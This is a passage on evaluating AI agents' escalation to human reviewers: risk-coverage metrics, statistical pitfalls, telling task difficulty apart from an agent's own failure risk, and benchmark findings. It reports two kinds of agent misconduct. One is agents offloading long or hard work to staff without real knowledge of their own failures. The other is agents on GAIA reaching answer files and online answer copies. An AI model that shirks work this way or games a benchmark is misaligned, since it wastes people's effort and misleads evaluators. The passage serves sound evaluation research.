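With 1,000 tasks, a failure at the very top of the ranking counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for very large samples, a failure's weight in AURC is $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with confidence no higher than the failure's. This weight grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1.

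Traub and colleagues illustrated the problem with toy rankings of 20 predictions. One ranking had lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC, because the other contained a very confident failure. Ten tasks are enough to reproduce this:

| Agent | Ranks of its failures | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-task example | 5, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.81 | 0.128 | 0.10 |
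| D | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.13 |
| E | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.19 |

D's AURC is worse than the 0.30 that random escalation would give, even though two of its three failures are in the last two places of its ranking. E has a better AURC than D, even though it fails more tasks and ranks them less well. At 70% coverage, D would let one error through and E would let through three. E makes fewer errors than D only if the agent keeps three tasks or fewer.

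The same reversal occurred with two methods of scoring confidence on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One came with higher accuracy and ranked its failures better, but AURC placed it eighth of 13 methods and the other fifth. AUGRC placed the better method third and the other seventh. The rankings differed because of a handful of the better method's 446 failures, four of which were among the 27% of images it was most confident about.

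Traub and colleagues found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of six image datasets. They ranked the methods by their average position over 500 resampled test sets, and used each measure to choose some of the training settings. In their rankings on the original test sets, without resampling, the top three differs on three datasets, and on two when the same settings are used for both measures.

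Luo and colleagues, who trained language models to minimise a version of AURC, defend the heavy weights on the grounds that errors in high-confidence cases are the hardest to remove, since those cases are likely to stay in the kept set as the operator raises the threshold. This is a good argument where an operator will act only on an agent's most confident answers. But Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order among highly confident cases usually means little. Three of these four researchers had earlier worked out AURC's statistical properties.

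AUGRC is also better suited to escalation because, if reviewers are always right, it ranks agents by their average cost over all coverages, whatever an error costs. AURC does not. The average cost per case at coverage $c$ is then $(1-c) + J/b$, where $b$ is the break-even failure rate, and averaging this over all coverages gives $\tfrac{1}{2} + \text{AUGRC}/b$.

AURC nevertheless remains common in 2026. *GroundControl* (2026) uses it for agents that navigate by camera and written instructions, and *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports it with AUROC and risk at 50% coverage. Luo and colleagues add accuracy at 10%, 25% and 50% coverage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses AUGRC and an area based on accuracy. *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (2026), which is about systems that read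 text from images, reports the error on released outputs and the coverage.

### What an area hides

Neither the areas nor AUROC depend on the agent's escalation threshold. If agent C in the previous section ranks tasks as agent A does, the two have the same AURC, AUGRC and AUROC, but C requires 18 more reviews because it escalates twice as many tasks. Even an agent that escalated everything would have the same areas if it ranked the tasks in that order. A good area therefore can't show that an agent's escalations were needed or reveal a badly set threshold.

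The areas also average over coverages that nobody intends to use. If the staff can review between 20% and 40% of cases, only coverages from 60% to 80% matter, but the average includes the whole curve. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a better AURC doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular target risk. Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over the relevant range only. This helps compare rankings, but to judge the escalations an evaluator still needs the agent's own coverage and selective risk, and the failure rate of the cases that it narrowly chose to escalate.

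In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested detectors of malicious Android apps over 30 months. They measured both the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) and the results at a threshold that they reset each month using only earlier scores. The detector with the best F1, a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms, never had the lowest excess AURC. For most detectors, setting aside the apps that scored below the threshold lowered F1 on the rest.

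The area under the curve also counts every error equally. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single model with a combination of two on 917 images of cervical cells. The combination cut AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0022, but it classified 14 abnormal cells as normal, compared with 10 for the single model, and this is the more harmful error in screening. If a wrong payment costs far more than a late reply, the evaluator can replace the 0s and 1s in $\ell$ with those costs.

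### Few cases at low coverage

The left end of the curve is based on very few cases. Suppose an agent is tested on 1,000 tasks and fails 10% of the tasks it keeps, at both 50% and 5% coverage. At 50% coverage, that is 50 failures in 500, with a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 13%. At 5% coverage, it is 5 failures in 50, and the interval widens to about 3% to 22%.

Luo and colleagues' test on medical exam questions shows how this can affect a conclusion. For each model, they chose a confidence threshold on 1,272 questions, aiming for at least 75% accuracy, and applied it to another 1,273. A model trained for calibration was 81.0% accurate on the first set but 72.2% on the second, missing the target, while their own model reached 78.9% on both. However, the calibrated model answered only about 18 questions in the second set (1.4% coverage) and got 13 right, so getting one more of them right would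 have met the target. The 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 47% to 90%, and the interval for Luo and colleagues' model, which answered about 38 questions, also includes 75%.

AURC has the same problem because it gives its largest weights to the same few cases. By an approximation from Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, estimating these weights from 100 cases gives an expected squared error about fifty times as large near the top 1% of confidence as in the middle. The estimates also tend to be too high for less confident cases and too low for the most confident ones. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, and the error in AURC falls at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, so quadrupling the sample roughly halves it. A simpler approximation that Franc and colleagues had proposed did not reliably get closer to the true value with more data.

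Areas from tests of very different sizes are hard to compare. With a 30% error rate, the oracle's AURC is 0.065 on ten tasks but $0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 = 0.050$ in the limit of infinitely many. The area also depends on the range of coverages included. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) uses the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better, from 10% coverage upwards. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, compared two warning signs of wrong answers in eight tests. One sign had the better AURC in six or seven of them, depending on the integration range, which the study being replicated had not stated.

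### Resampling tasks and repeating runs

Evaluators usually put an interval on an area with the *bootstrap*. The evaluator draws $N$ tasks at random from the $N$ in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the area. The evaluator repeats this about a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two agents, the evaluator calculates both areas on the same draw and records the difference.

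This interval reflects how much the result depends on which tasks were in the test, but not how much it would change if the agent ran the same tasks again. Cochran notes this limit for the intervals in the replication, which come from one run per problem. The original study, by Zhao, found that a model is more often right when its uncertainty falls at every step of its reasoning, but the size of the effect varied widely between runs. On 300 maths problems, such answers were more accurate than the rest by 21.9 percentage points in the main run. Three more runs with different random seeds gave differences of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points. For agents, whose runs are longer and can diverge early, evaluators should run each task several times, then compute the interval by resampling both the tasks and the runs within each task.

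Resampling should keep tasks that share material together. The study of video question answering resamples whole videos instead of single questions, because answers about the same video are likely to be right or wrong together. One of its benchmarks has only 34 test videos, so the results on that benchmark are less certain than the number of questions suggests. For an agent, the equivalent is to group tasks by customer or software project and resample whole groups.

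### Tied scores

Ties add variation that no bootstrap removes unless the software handles ties properly. When the tasks at ranks 5 to 8 of the ten-task example are tied, AURC ranges from 0.092 if the two failures among them come last in the data file to 0.159 if they come first. The averaging formula from *ShiftGuard* gives 0.125. The effect is larger when an agent has only a few levels of confidence. In the *Concurrent Criterion Validation* study, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw an answer and whether to bet on it. These choices give four confidence levels for 524 questions, so a fixed coverage such as 50% will usually split a tied group.

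### Wrong answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, an agent's correct answer counts as a failure, often a confident one. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that the most confident failures of both methods were ambiguous or mislabelled images. With 1,000 tasks, one wrong key at the top of the confidence ranking adds 0.0075 to AURC and 0.001 to AUGRC. Agent benchmarks such as τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, have the same problem. Evaluators can reduce this error with little work by checking the keys for the agent's most confident failures, which affect the area most.

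### Pooling across folds and domains

When data is limited, evaluators often train a model several times and test each version on a different part of the data, called a fold. Albzour and Lam did this with five folds. The single model's AURC was 0.0045 when they averaged the five areas, but 0.0072 when they put all the predictions into one ranking. For the combination of two models, the figures were 0.0022 and 0.0020. The combination therefore reduced AURC by 52% under averaging and 72% under the single ranking. Albzour and Lam explain that they had rescaled confidence separately in each fold, so a score of 0.9 did not mean the same thing in every fold.

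Pooling different kinds of work can also make an agent look better at identifying its own failures than it is. Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests and fails on 10, and handles 100 technical faults and fails on 50. It states 90% confidence on every refund and 60% on every fault. Within each domain, its confidence is the same for successes and failures, so its AUROC is 0.5. In the pooled ranking, every refund comes before every fault, and the AUROC rises to 0.74. An operator could use the confidence scores to send all the faults to staff, but not to pick out the 50 faults the agent fails on.

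## Telling the agent's own failure risk apart from task difficulty

Hard tasks fail more often than easy ones, so an agent that escalates whatever looks hard lowers its selective risk by escalating more, even if it has no information specific to its own errors. Pooling refunds and technical faults caused the same confusion between task difficulty and the agent's own failure risk on a small scale.

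Suppose an agent receives 50 easy tasks, 2 of which it would fail, and 50 hard ones, 20 of which it would fail. It can see which tasks are hard but not which of them it will fail, and it escalates 40 of the hard ones at random. On average the result is:

| | All tasks | Kept | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 failures in 50 (4%) | 2 in 50 (4%) | none |
| Hard | 20 in 50 (40%) | 4 in 10 (40%) | 16 in 40 (40%) |
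| Total | 22 in 100 (22%) | 6 in 60 (10%) | 16 in 40 (40%) |

Selective risk falls from 22% to 10%, and the escalated tasks fail almost twice as often as tasks in general. A ranking that only puts easy tasks before hard ones has an AUROC of 0.76. But among the hard tasks, the agent fails 40% of both those it keeps and those it escalates, so the risk–coverage curve for hard tasks alone is flat.

These escalations may still be worthwhile. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the reviews and errors under the agent's policy are equivalent to 64 reviews, compared with 88 for never escalating. However, a fixed rule that sends every hard task to staff lowers the total to 58 and needs no judgement from the agent. An agent with some ability to predict its own failures could do better than both. If it escalated only 20 hard tasks and would have failed 16 of them, the total would be 44.

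### Curves within difficulty bands

The most direct check is to sort the tasks into bands of similar difficulty and draw a risk–coverage curve for each band. The bands must be based on something other than the agent's own results, such as a benchmark's difficulty levels, the time people need, or the share of other agents that fail. If a curve falls well below its band's flat line, the agent's escalations predict its failures better than the difficulty band alone does. If every band's curve is flat, the escalations track only difficulty.

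A flat curve indicates offloading only if the band's failure rate is also below the break-even rate. In the example, the agent fails 40% of hard tasks, so escalating them is worthwhile when an error is as bad as four reviews. If an error were only as bad as two reviews, the break-even rate would be 50%, and the same escalations would raise the total from 44 to 52.

Narrow bands contain few failures, so their failure rates are hard to estimate. The agent in the example kept 10 hard tasks and failed 4, which gives a 95% interval of 12% to 74% for its failure rate. Wide bands avoid this problem, but tasks within each band still differ in difficulty, and an agent can exploit those differences too.

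An evaluator can also compute AUROC within bands. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how difficulty gets into the pooled figure:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both members come from the same group. In the example, 41% of pairs lie within a band, with an AUROC of 0.5, and the rest compare an easy task with a hard one, with an AUROC of 0.94. The weighted average is the 0.76 above.

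Evaluators have compared how well scores separate successes from failures across the difficulty levels of GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Using an agent's own escalations to draw a risk–coverage curve within each difficulty band is still a proposal. Most of the evidence on agents comes from predictors outside the agent and from repeated runs of a single task, which is the narrowest band.

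### Repeated runs of the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example in which an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring each run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within each task. On 80,036 recorded runs of coding agents, this kind of score reached 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run reached 0.686 overall, but only 0.543 within tasks.

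Pooled figures hide this weakness because so few of their comparisons are within a task. In the same study, more than 99.9% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. Results for models answering questions are similar. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses a model's internal activations four tokens into its reasoning to predict whether the answer will be right. The rebuilt method had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but 0.496 within problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured the gap between a model's top two candidates for the next token. This gap separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.801 across questions and 0.583 within them.

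A fixed rule based on task type can be hard to beat. On a benchmark covering ten domains and 17 models, *Disentangling* ranked runs using only the task's domain and official difficulty tier. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.826, while predictors that read the early part of the run reached at most 0.752.

The within-task test suits only agents that escalate during or after a run. An agent that decides whether to escalate before it starts can at best rank tasks by its own failure rate, as the score of 0.945 does. The fair test for such an agent compares different tasks that are equally hard for other agents.

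Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of 16 other models that failed it. Difficulty alone predicted the seven models' failures with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the run. Once difficulty and the model's identity were known, information from the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

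Shi and Assunção also examined repeated runs of two older Llama models. Problem difficulty explained 53% of the variation in outcomes, and chance variation between runs explained 42%. Only 4.6% came from particular models being better at particular problems. If that holds for newer agents, an agent that predicts its failures from general difficulty is already close to the best prediction it can make before starting. Its escalations would then fail to beat a fixed rule because it has little private knowledge to add, not because it is shirking.

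The cause of a failure also affects what to do about it. A problem that most models fail is a good candidate for escalation to a person. If one model is weak, a stronger model may be cheaper than a person, and if a single run went wrong, the same agent may succeed on a second try. An agent that escalates after every bad run may therefore waste staff time even when it is right that it failed.

Signs of trouble become clearer as a run goes on. In the *Disentangling* data, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. It was also higher for weaker models, and on the 17-model benchmark it was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

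The agent's own doubts may be less informative. When Kaddour and colleagues asked copies of the models to judge runs in progress, confidence fell over the run in 71% of cases for GPT-5.2 Codex and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the average confidence for successful runs stayed within 5 percentage points of the average for failed runs throughout. An agent that escalated whenever its confidence dropped would hand over many runs that would have succeeded, along with those that would have failed.

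### Length and human completion time as baselines

In a second test, which needs no bands, the evaluator ranks the same tasks by length, draws the resulting risk–coverage curve next to the agent's, and compares the two at the agent's own coverage. The natural measure of length is the time a person would need if the agent escalates before starting, or the number of steps taken if it escalates after an attempt. If the agent's selective risk is no lower than the length ranking's, a rule such as "send anything over two hours to staff" would have worked as well.

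The evaluator can look for offloading more directly by taking only the tasks that the agent would have completed and comparing how often it escalated the long ones and the short ones. If it escalated 60% of the long tasks and 10% of the short ones, it was avoiding long work or wrongly expecting to fail at it. Using this comparison or the human-time baseline to assess agents' own escalations is still a proposal. Researchers have so far used length baselines mainly to check predictors outside the agent.

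The measure of length has to be available when the agent decides whether to escalate. Some studies make predictions at 25% of a run's steps, but finding that point requires knowing the run's final length. *Disentangling* found that a predictor's AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark and 0.57 at a fixed turn that revealed about as much of the run. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

Run length is also an ambiguous signal. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it studied took more steps on harder tasks. The relationship between run length and failure reversed depending on whether the comparison was between one agent's runs on different tasks or different agents' runs on the same task.

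The best-known comparison with a length baseline for agents is Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They scored each chunk of an agent's written reasoning by how abstract or detailed it was, then used a classifier to predict failure from how the scores rose and fell over the run. Their companion paper, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, describes one way to get such scores, in which a language model compares chunks in pairs and a ranking is then fitted to its judgements.

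The classifier predicted the failures of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with an AUROC of 0.89. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, using it to filter five DeepSeek-V3.2 attempts per problem raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. Its coverage–accuracy curve, which plots accuracy instead of risk, was above the length-only baseline at every point. The method did not work on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond or on the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-30B.

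This shows that the shape of the reasoning contains information that its length does not, but difficulty could still account for much of the 0.89, since hard tasks may produce reasoning of a different shape. A related method shows why this matters. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), the structure of an agent's actions predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.659 for length. When *Disentangling* rebuilt that method and applied it after one turn, it scored 0.507 within tasks, barely better than chance.

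The science result is stronger evidence. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report that filtering recovered 39.5% of the gap between a typical attempt and the best of five, which suggests that the classifier was choosing among attempts at the same problem. If so, difficulty can't explain the gain, because it was the same for all five attempts. Either way, the result applies to an outside classifier, not to the agent's own escalations.

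### The swap test

A third test is whether an agent's escalations predict its own failures better than another model's escalations do. Suppose agents F and G receive the same 50 hard tasks, and each would fail 20 of them and escalates 20. The evaluator counts F's failures among the tasks F escalated, then among the tasks G escalated.

| F's failures among the 20 tasks F escalated | F's failures among the 20 tasks G escalated | Likely explanation |
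|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | F knows something about its own failures that G does not |
| 12 | 12 | Both respond to the same useful signs of difficulty |
| 8 | 8 | Neither does better than choosing hard tasks at random |

The last result indicates offloading if the 40% failure rate is below the break-even rate. The middle result doesn't indicate offloading, since F's escalations are well targeted, but it means an operator could use G to decide when F should hand over.

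If G is a better judge than F, its choices may predict F's failures well even when F has some private knowledge. The evaluator should therefore run the test in both directions and look separately at the tasks that only one agent fails, since general difficulty can't explain why F fails one of those tasks and G another. The two agents should also escalate the same number of tasks, because models can rate work by particular authors more favorably. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, GPT's estimates of the chance of success were 23 points higher for its own code than for other models' code, while Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's code than for its own.

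No one has run the proposed swap test on agents' escalations. The closest experiments test whether models can predict better than outsiders whether their own answers are correct.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the two models could also see Llama's answer, Qwen's predictions were better than Llama's, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

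Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on the past successes and failures of eight models. At a selective risk of 5%, its predictions allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence. That comparison favors the smaller model, because Llama's confidence had no such training. A predictor trained on one model's record narrowed the difference to 10.8%. Still, a record of past results may be more useful to an operator than the agent's own confidence.

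In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that a model might have but not state. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models as they read a question. On full test sets, classifiers generally predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well from another model's activations as from its own. But the models' correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a classifier using another model's activations could do well by predicting whether that other model would answer correctly.

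On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. This result is the best reason to restrict the swap test to tasks with different outcomes. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model has some private signal of whether it has retrieved a fact from memory. An agent's activations may therefore be more useful for predicting its failures when it looks up a customer policy than when it plans a long calculation, but tests of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answering single questions can't establish that.

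Studies of behaviour other than correctness disagree on whether a model's own account predicts its behaviour better than another model's does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pressure. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own decision helped others predict its later behaviour more than an explanation from a model in a different family did, even when that model was stronger. Some of that advantage may come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but it also appeared in models that don't reason in writing first.

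### Coverage in hours of work

Coverage counts a ten-minute case and a ten-hour case equally, so it can hide an agent's avoidance of long work. *Workload-weighted coverage* corrects this by counting hours. If $w_i$ is the time a person would need for case $i$, it is

$$c_w = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

Suppose 80 tasks take one hour each and 20 take ten hours each, for a total of 280 hours. An agent that escalates the 20 long tasks has 80% coverage by count but only 29% by hours, because it does 80 of the 280 hours of work. An agent that escalates 20 short tasks instead also has 80% coverage by count, but 93% by hours.

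A low figure is a reason to look at the long tasks, and a closer look may show that the agent would fail most of them. The break-even failure rate for those tasks also changes if the person has to do the whole job. If any error does as much harm as losing 20 hours of the person's time, the break-even rate is 5% for a one-hour task and 50% for a ten-hour task. An agent that would fail 30% of the ten-hour tasks should then keep them. If errors on the ten-hour tasks do ten times as much harm, the break-even rate is 5% for both lengths, and the agent should hand the ten-hour tasks over.

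*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used in German breast screening that tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, taking 39 seconds on average compared with 67 seconds for the rest. If the system had handled the tagged examinations without radiologists, its coverage would have been 59% by count and about 46% by reading time. The tag may itself have made radiologists read faster, in which case the tagged examinations' true share of the work is somewhat higher.

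Reviewers' total workload matters as well. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* estimated that using AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each examination in Norway would halve the work of screen-reading. The effect on radiologists' overall workload would be only low to moderate, because each reading takes less than a minute and they have many other duties.

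### Errors of unequal severity

Like the area under the curve, selective risk counts every error equally. Suppose two agents each keep 80 cases and make 4 errors, so both have a selective risk of 5%. A routine error costs as much as 2 reviews, and a wrong payment costs as much as 100. If the first agent makes four routine errors and the second makes three routine errors and one wrong payment, the first agent's errors cost as much as 8 reviews and the second's cost as much as 106.

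If we set each failure's loss $\ell_i$ to its harm $s_i$ instead of 1, the curve shows the average harm per kept case. The agent should then escalate cases in order of expected harm, $p_i s_i$, starting with the highest, where $p_i$ is the chance of failure. In this example the break-even rate is 50% for routine cases and 1% for payments, so the agent should escalate a payment with a 2% chance of failure but keep a routine case with a 30% chance.

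An agent that follows this rule may look as if it is offloading work. If it escalates 100 such payments, it would have completed 98 of them correctly, so its escalated-set failure rate is only 2%. But the two errors would have cost as much as 200 reviews, twice the cost of checking all 100 payments. An evaluator should therefore weight errors by severity before treating a low escalated-set failure rate as a fault. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real paid jobs, makes the same point with a model of economic value. In that model, human help becomes worth its cost as jobs become more valuable, and it is best for a person to do the most valuable jobs entirely.

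Severity also matters when interpreting the German screening figures. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal. If nobody had read those examinations, missing these cancers would have meant an error rate of about 0.01%. The 20 cancers were 1.2% of all those found in that group of women.

### Uneven effects on subgroups

A falling curve can also hide a group for which escalation doesn't help. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five sets of images and texts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more. But on a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the group where it was already lowest. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next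 worst.

Some groups have many confident errors. For example, a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs in X-rays may learn to rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. It will then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. A confidence threshold keeps these cases while dropping easier, less confident ones, so the group's error rate can rise.

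Jones and colleagues measured the effect against a *group-agnostic reference*. This hypothetical classifier makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions as the real one at each threshold, but spreads them over cases without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. The disparities shrank when Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention.

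Later work shows that no single fix works in every case. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested models that label photographs by comparing them with text. On photographs of birds, many against unusual backgrounds, one model aiming to answer 80% of cases had an error rate of 28.1% for the worst group, compared with 22.7% for the reference. A different confidence score made coverage much more even but raised the overall error rate by 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the worst group's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

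Setting a separate threshold for each group is another option, but it greatly reduces coverage. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With thresholds for each domain and difficulty level, two of three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a set of school science questions. Coverage fell by 22 to 37 points. On a harder set of questions, one of those two models abstained on every question.

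Groups may also differ in how often their cases go to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when models are least certain about under-represented groups. But unequal rates can also come from differences in task difficulty. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), systems that predict pupils' answers deferred on 15–18% of cases for younger year groups and 22–29% for older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder mathematics questions. An evaluator can check this by comparing deferral rates for the two age groups on questions of similar difficulty. If the rate is still higher for older pupils, difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap.

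## What tests of language-model agents have found

Researchers have tested agents' escalations by asking an agent how confident it is after it finishes a task, by letting it choose between acting and escalating, and by setting tasks that it can't complete without asking a question. The newest models in these tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026, and both companies have released newer models since.

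### Confidence stated after the task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds in a database. Their protocol called for five runs of each task.

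After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the full record of the run in view. They used this method because companies that sell access to leading models generally don't show customers the models' internal probabilities. If the reply had no readable number, they calculated a score from the errors during the run. The agents had no option to escalate, so every run has an outcome and the curves extend to full coverage.

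Newer models were better calibrated, and Anthropic's improved most. Newer models were also better at separating successes from failures, as measured by AUROC, on τ-bench. They were not noticeably better at this on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones.

The progress on τ-bench started from a low level. Rabanser and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage, which is a risk–coverage curve turned upside down. On τ-bench, using most agents' confidence to pick cases for review looked no different from picking them at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to pick out cases for review, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the strongest.

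Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, gives the scores behind these findings. On its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent succeeded 79.2% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.57, barely above guessing, while the least accurate succeeded 12.9% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.73. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance with so few agents.

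Accuracy and calibration rise together in that table, with a correlation of about 0.77. Part of this correlation is arithmetic. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task is 77 points too confident if it succeeds 13% of the time, but only 11 points too confident if it succeeds 79% of the time. Better calibration in newer models may therefore come partly from their higher success rates. The agent's confidence can't be used to predict which tasks it will fail in either case, because it is the same for all of them.

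The table also shows that a good ranking can make up for lower accuracy. Another agent on GAIA had an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUROC of 0.80. The formula that links AUROC and accuracy to the area under the joint-risk curve gives this agent an area of about 0.093, the same as for the agent with 79.2% accuracy. The more accurate agent lets through fewer errors than the other when the operator escalates few tasks, but more when the operator escalates many.

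### How few tasks lie behind a curve

The dashboard has a page for each agent on each benchmark. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an AUROC of 0.720, while *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 60.3% and 0.567. OpenAI released the two models less than five months apart, so the rise in AUROC looks like rapid progress in recognising failures.

But the evidence is limited. Those accuracies match 62 and 47 successes in 78 runs, which would mean three runs of each task instead of five. If so, GPT-5.5's consistency score implies that 21 of the 26 tasks had the same outcome in every run. Its 16 failures must then have come from only seven or eight tasks, so a change in its confidence on one of them could visibly change the curve.

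If all 78 runs were independent, the 95% interval for AUROC would be roughly 0.58 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and 0.44 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives an AUROC of 0.411 for that older model. This is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but that difference could also be due to chance.

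Ties in stated confidence may also matter. The published formula for AUROC gives no credit when a success and a failure have the same stated confidence, whereas the usual definition gives half. If the software follows the published formula, agents that repeat the same few confidence values will score too low.

### Correcting the answer keys

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that original set warns that 24 of them have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions. Cuadron and colleagues had identified these in 2025, and Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 for their main results.

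The correction makes an agent seem better at recognizing its own failures. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page reports that the model, at its highest reasoning effort, had an AUROC of 0.623 on all 50 tasks and 0.747 on the 26 clean ones. Its calibration score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.810. Wrong answer keys lower both scores because correct, confident answers are counted as failures. Some of the gain may have another cause, since the 24 excluded tasks may also differ in difficulty.

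Removing flawed tasks from a benchmark also removes some that are useful for studying escalation. A wrong answer key is just an error in the benchmark, but when a policy contradicts itself or a request is ambiguous, a careful agent should ask somebody.

On GAIA, the Princeton team found that agents could open a folder containing the correct answer, could tell from file paths which benchmark they were taking, and often went straight to online copies of the answers. An agent that has found the answers is confident and correct for reasons unrelated to its ability, so its risk–coverage curve will look better than it should. The team closed these routes before running the final tests.

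### Choosing between acting and escalating

Stated confidence may not predict whether an agent escalates when it has the choice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models that choice, using four sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

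Each case took two conversation turns. In the first, the model read the case and an accuracy signal, a sentence giving how often a simple rule had been right on similar cases. For a loan, the signal might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers ran 250 cases in each condition, or 50 where the model reasoned at length.

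Each model's implicit threshold was the accuracy at which a straight line, fitted to its escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, crossed 50%.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
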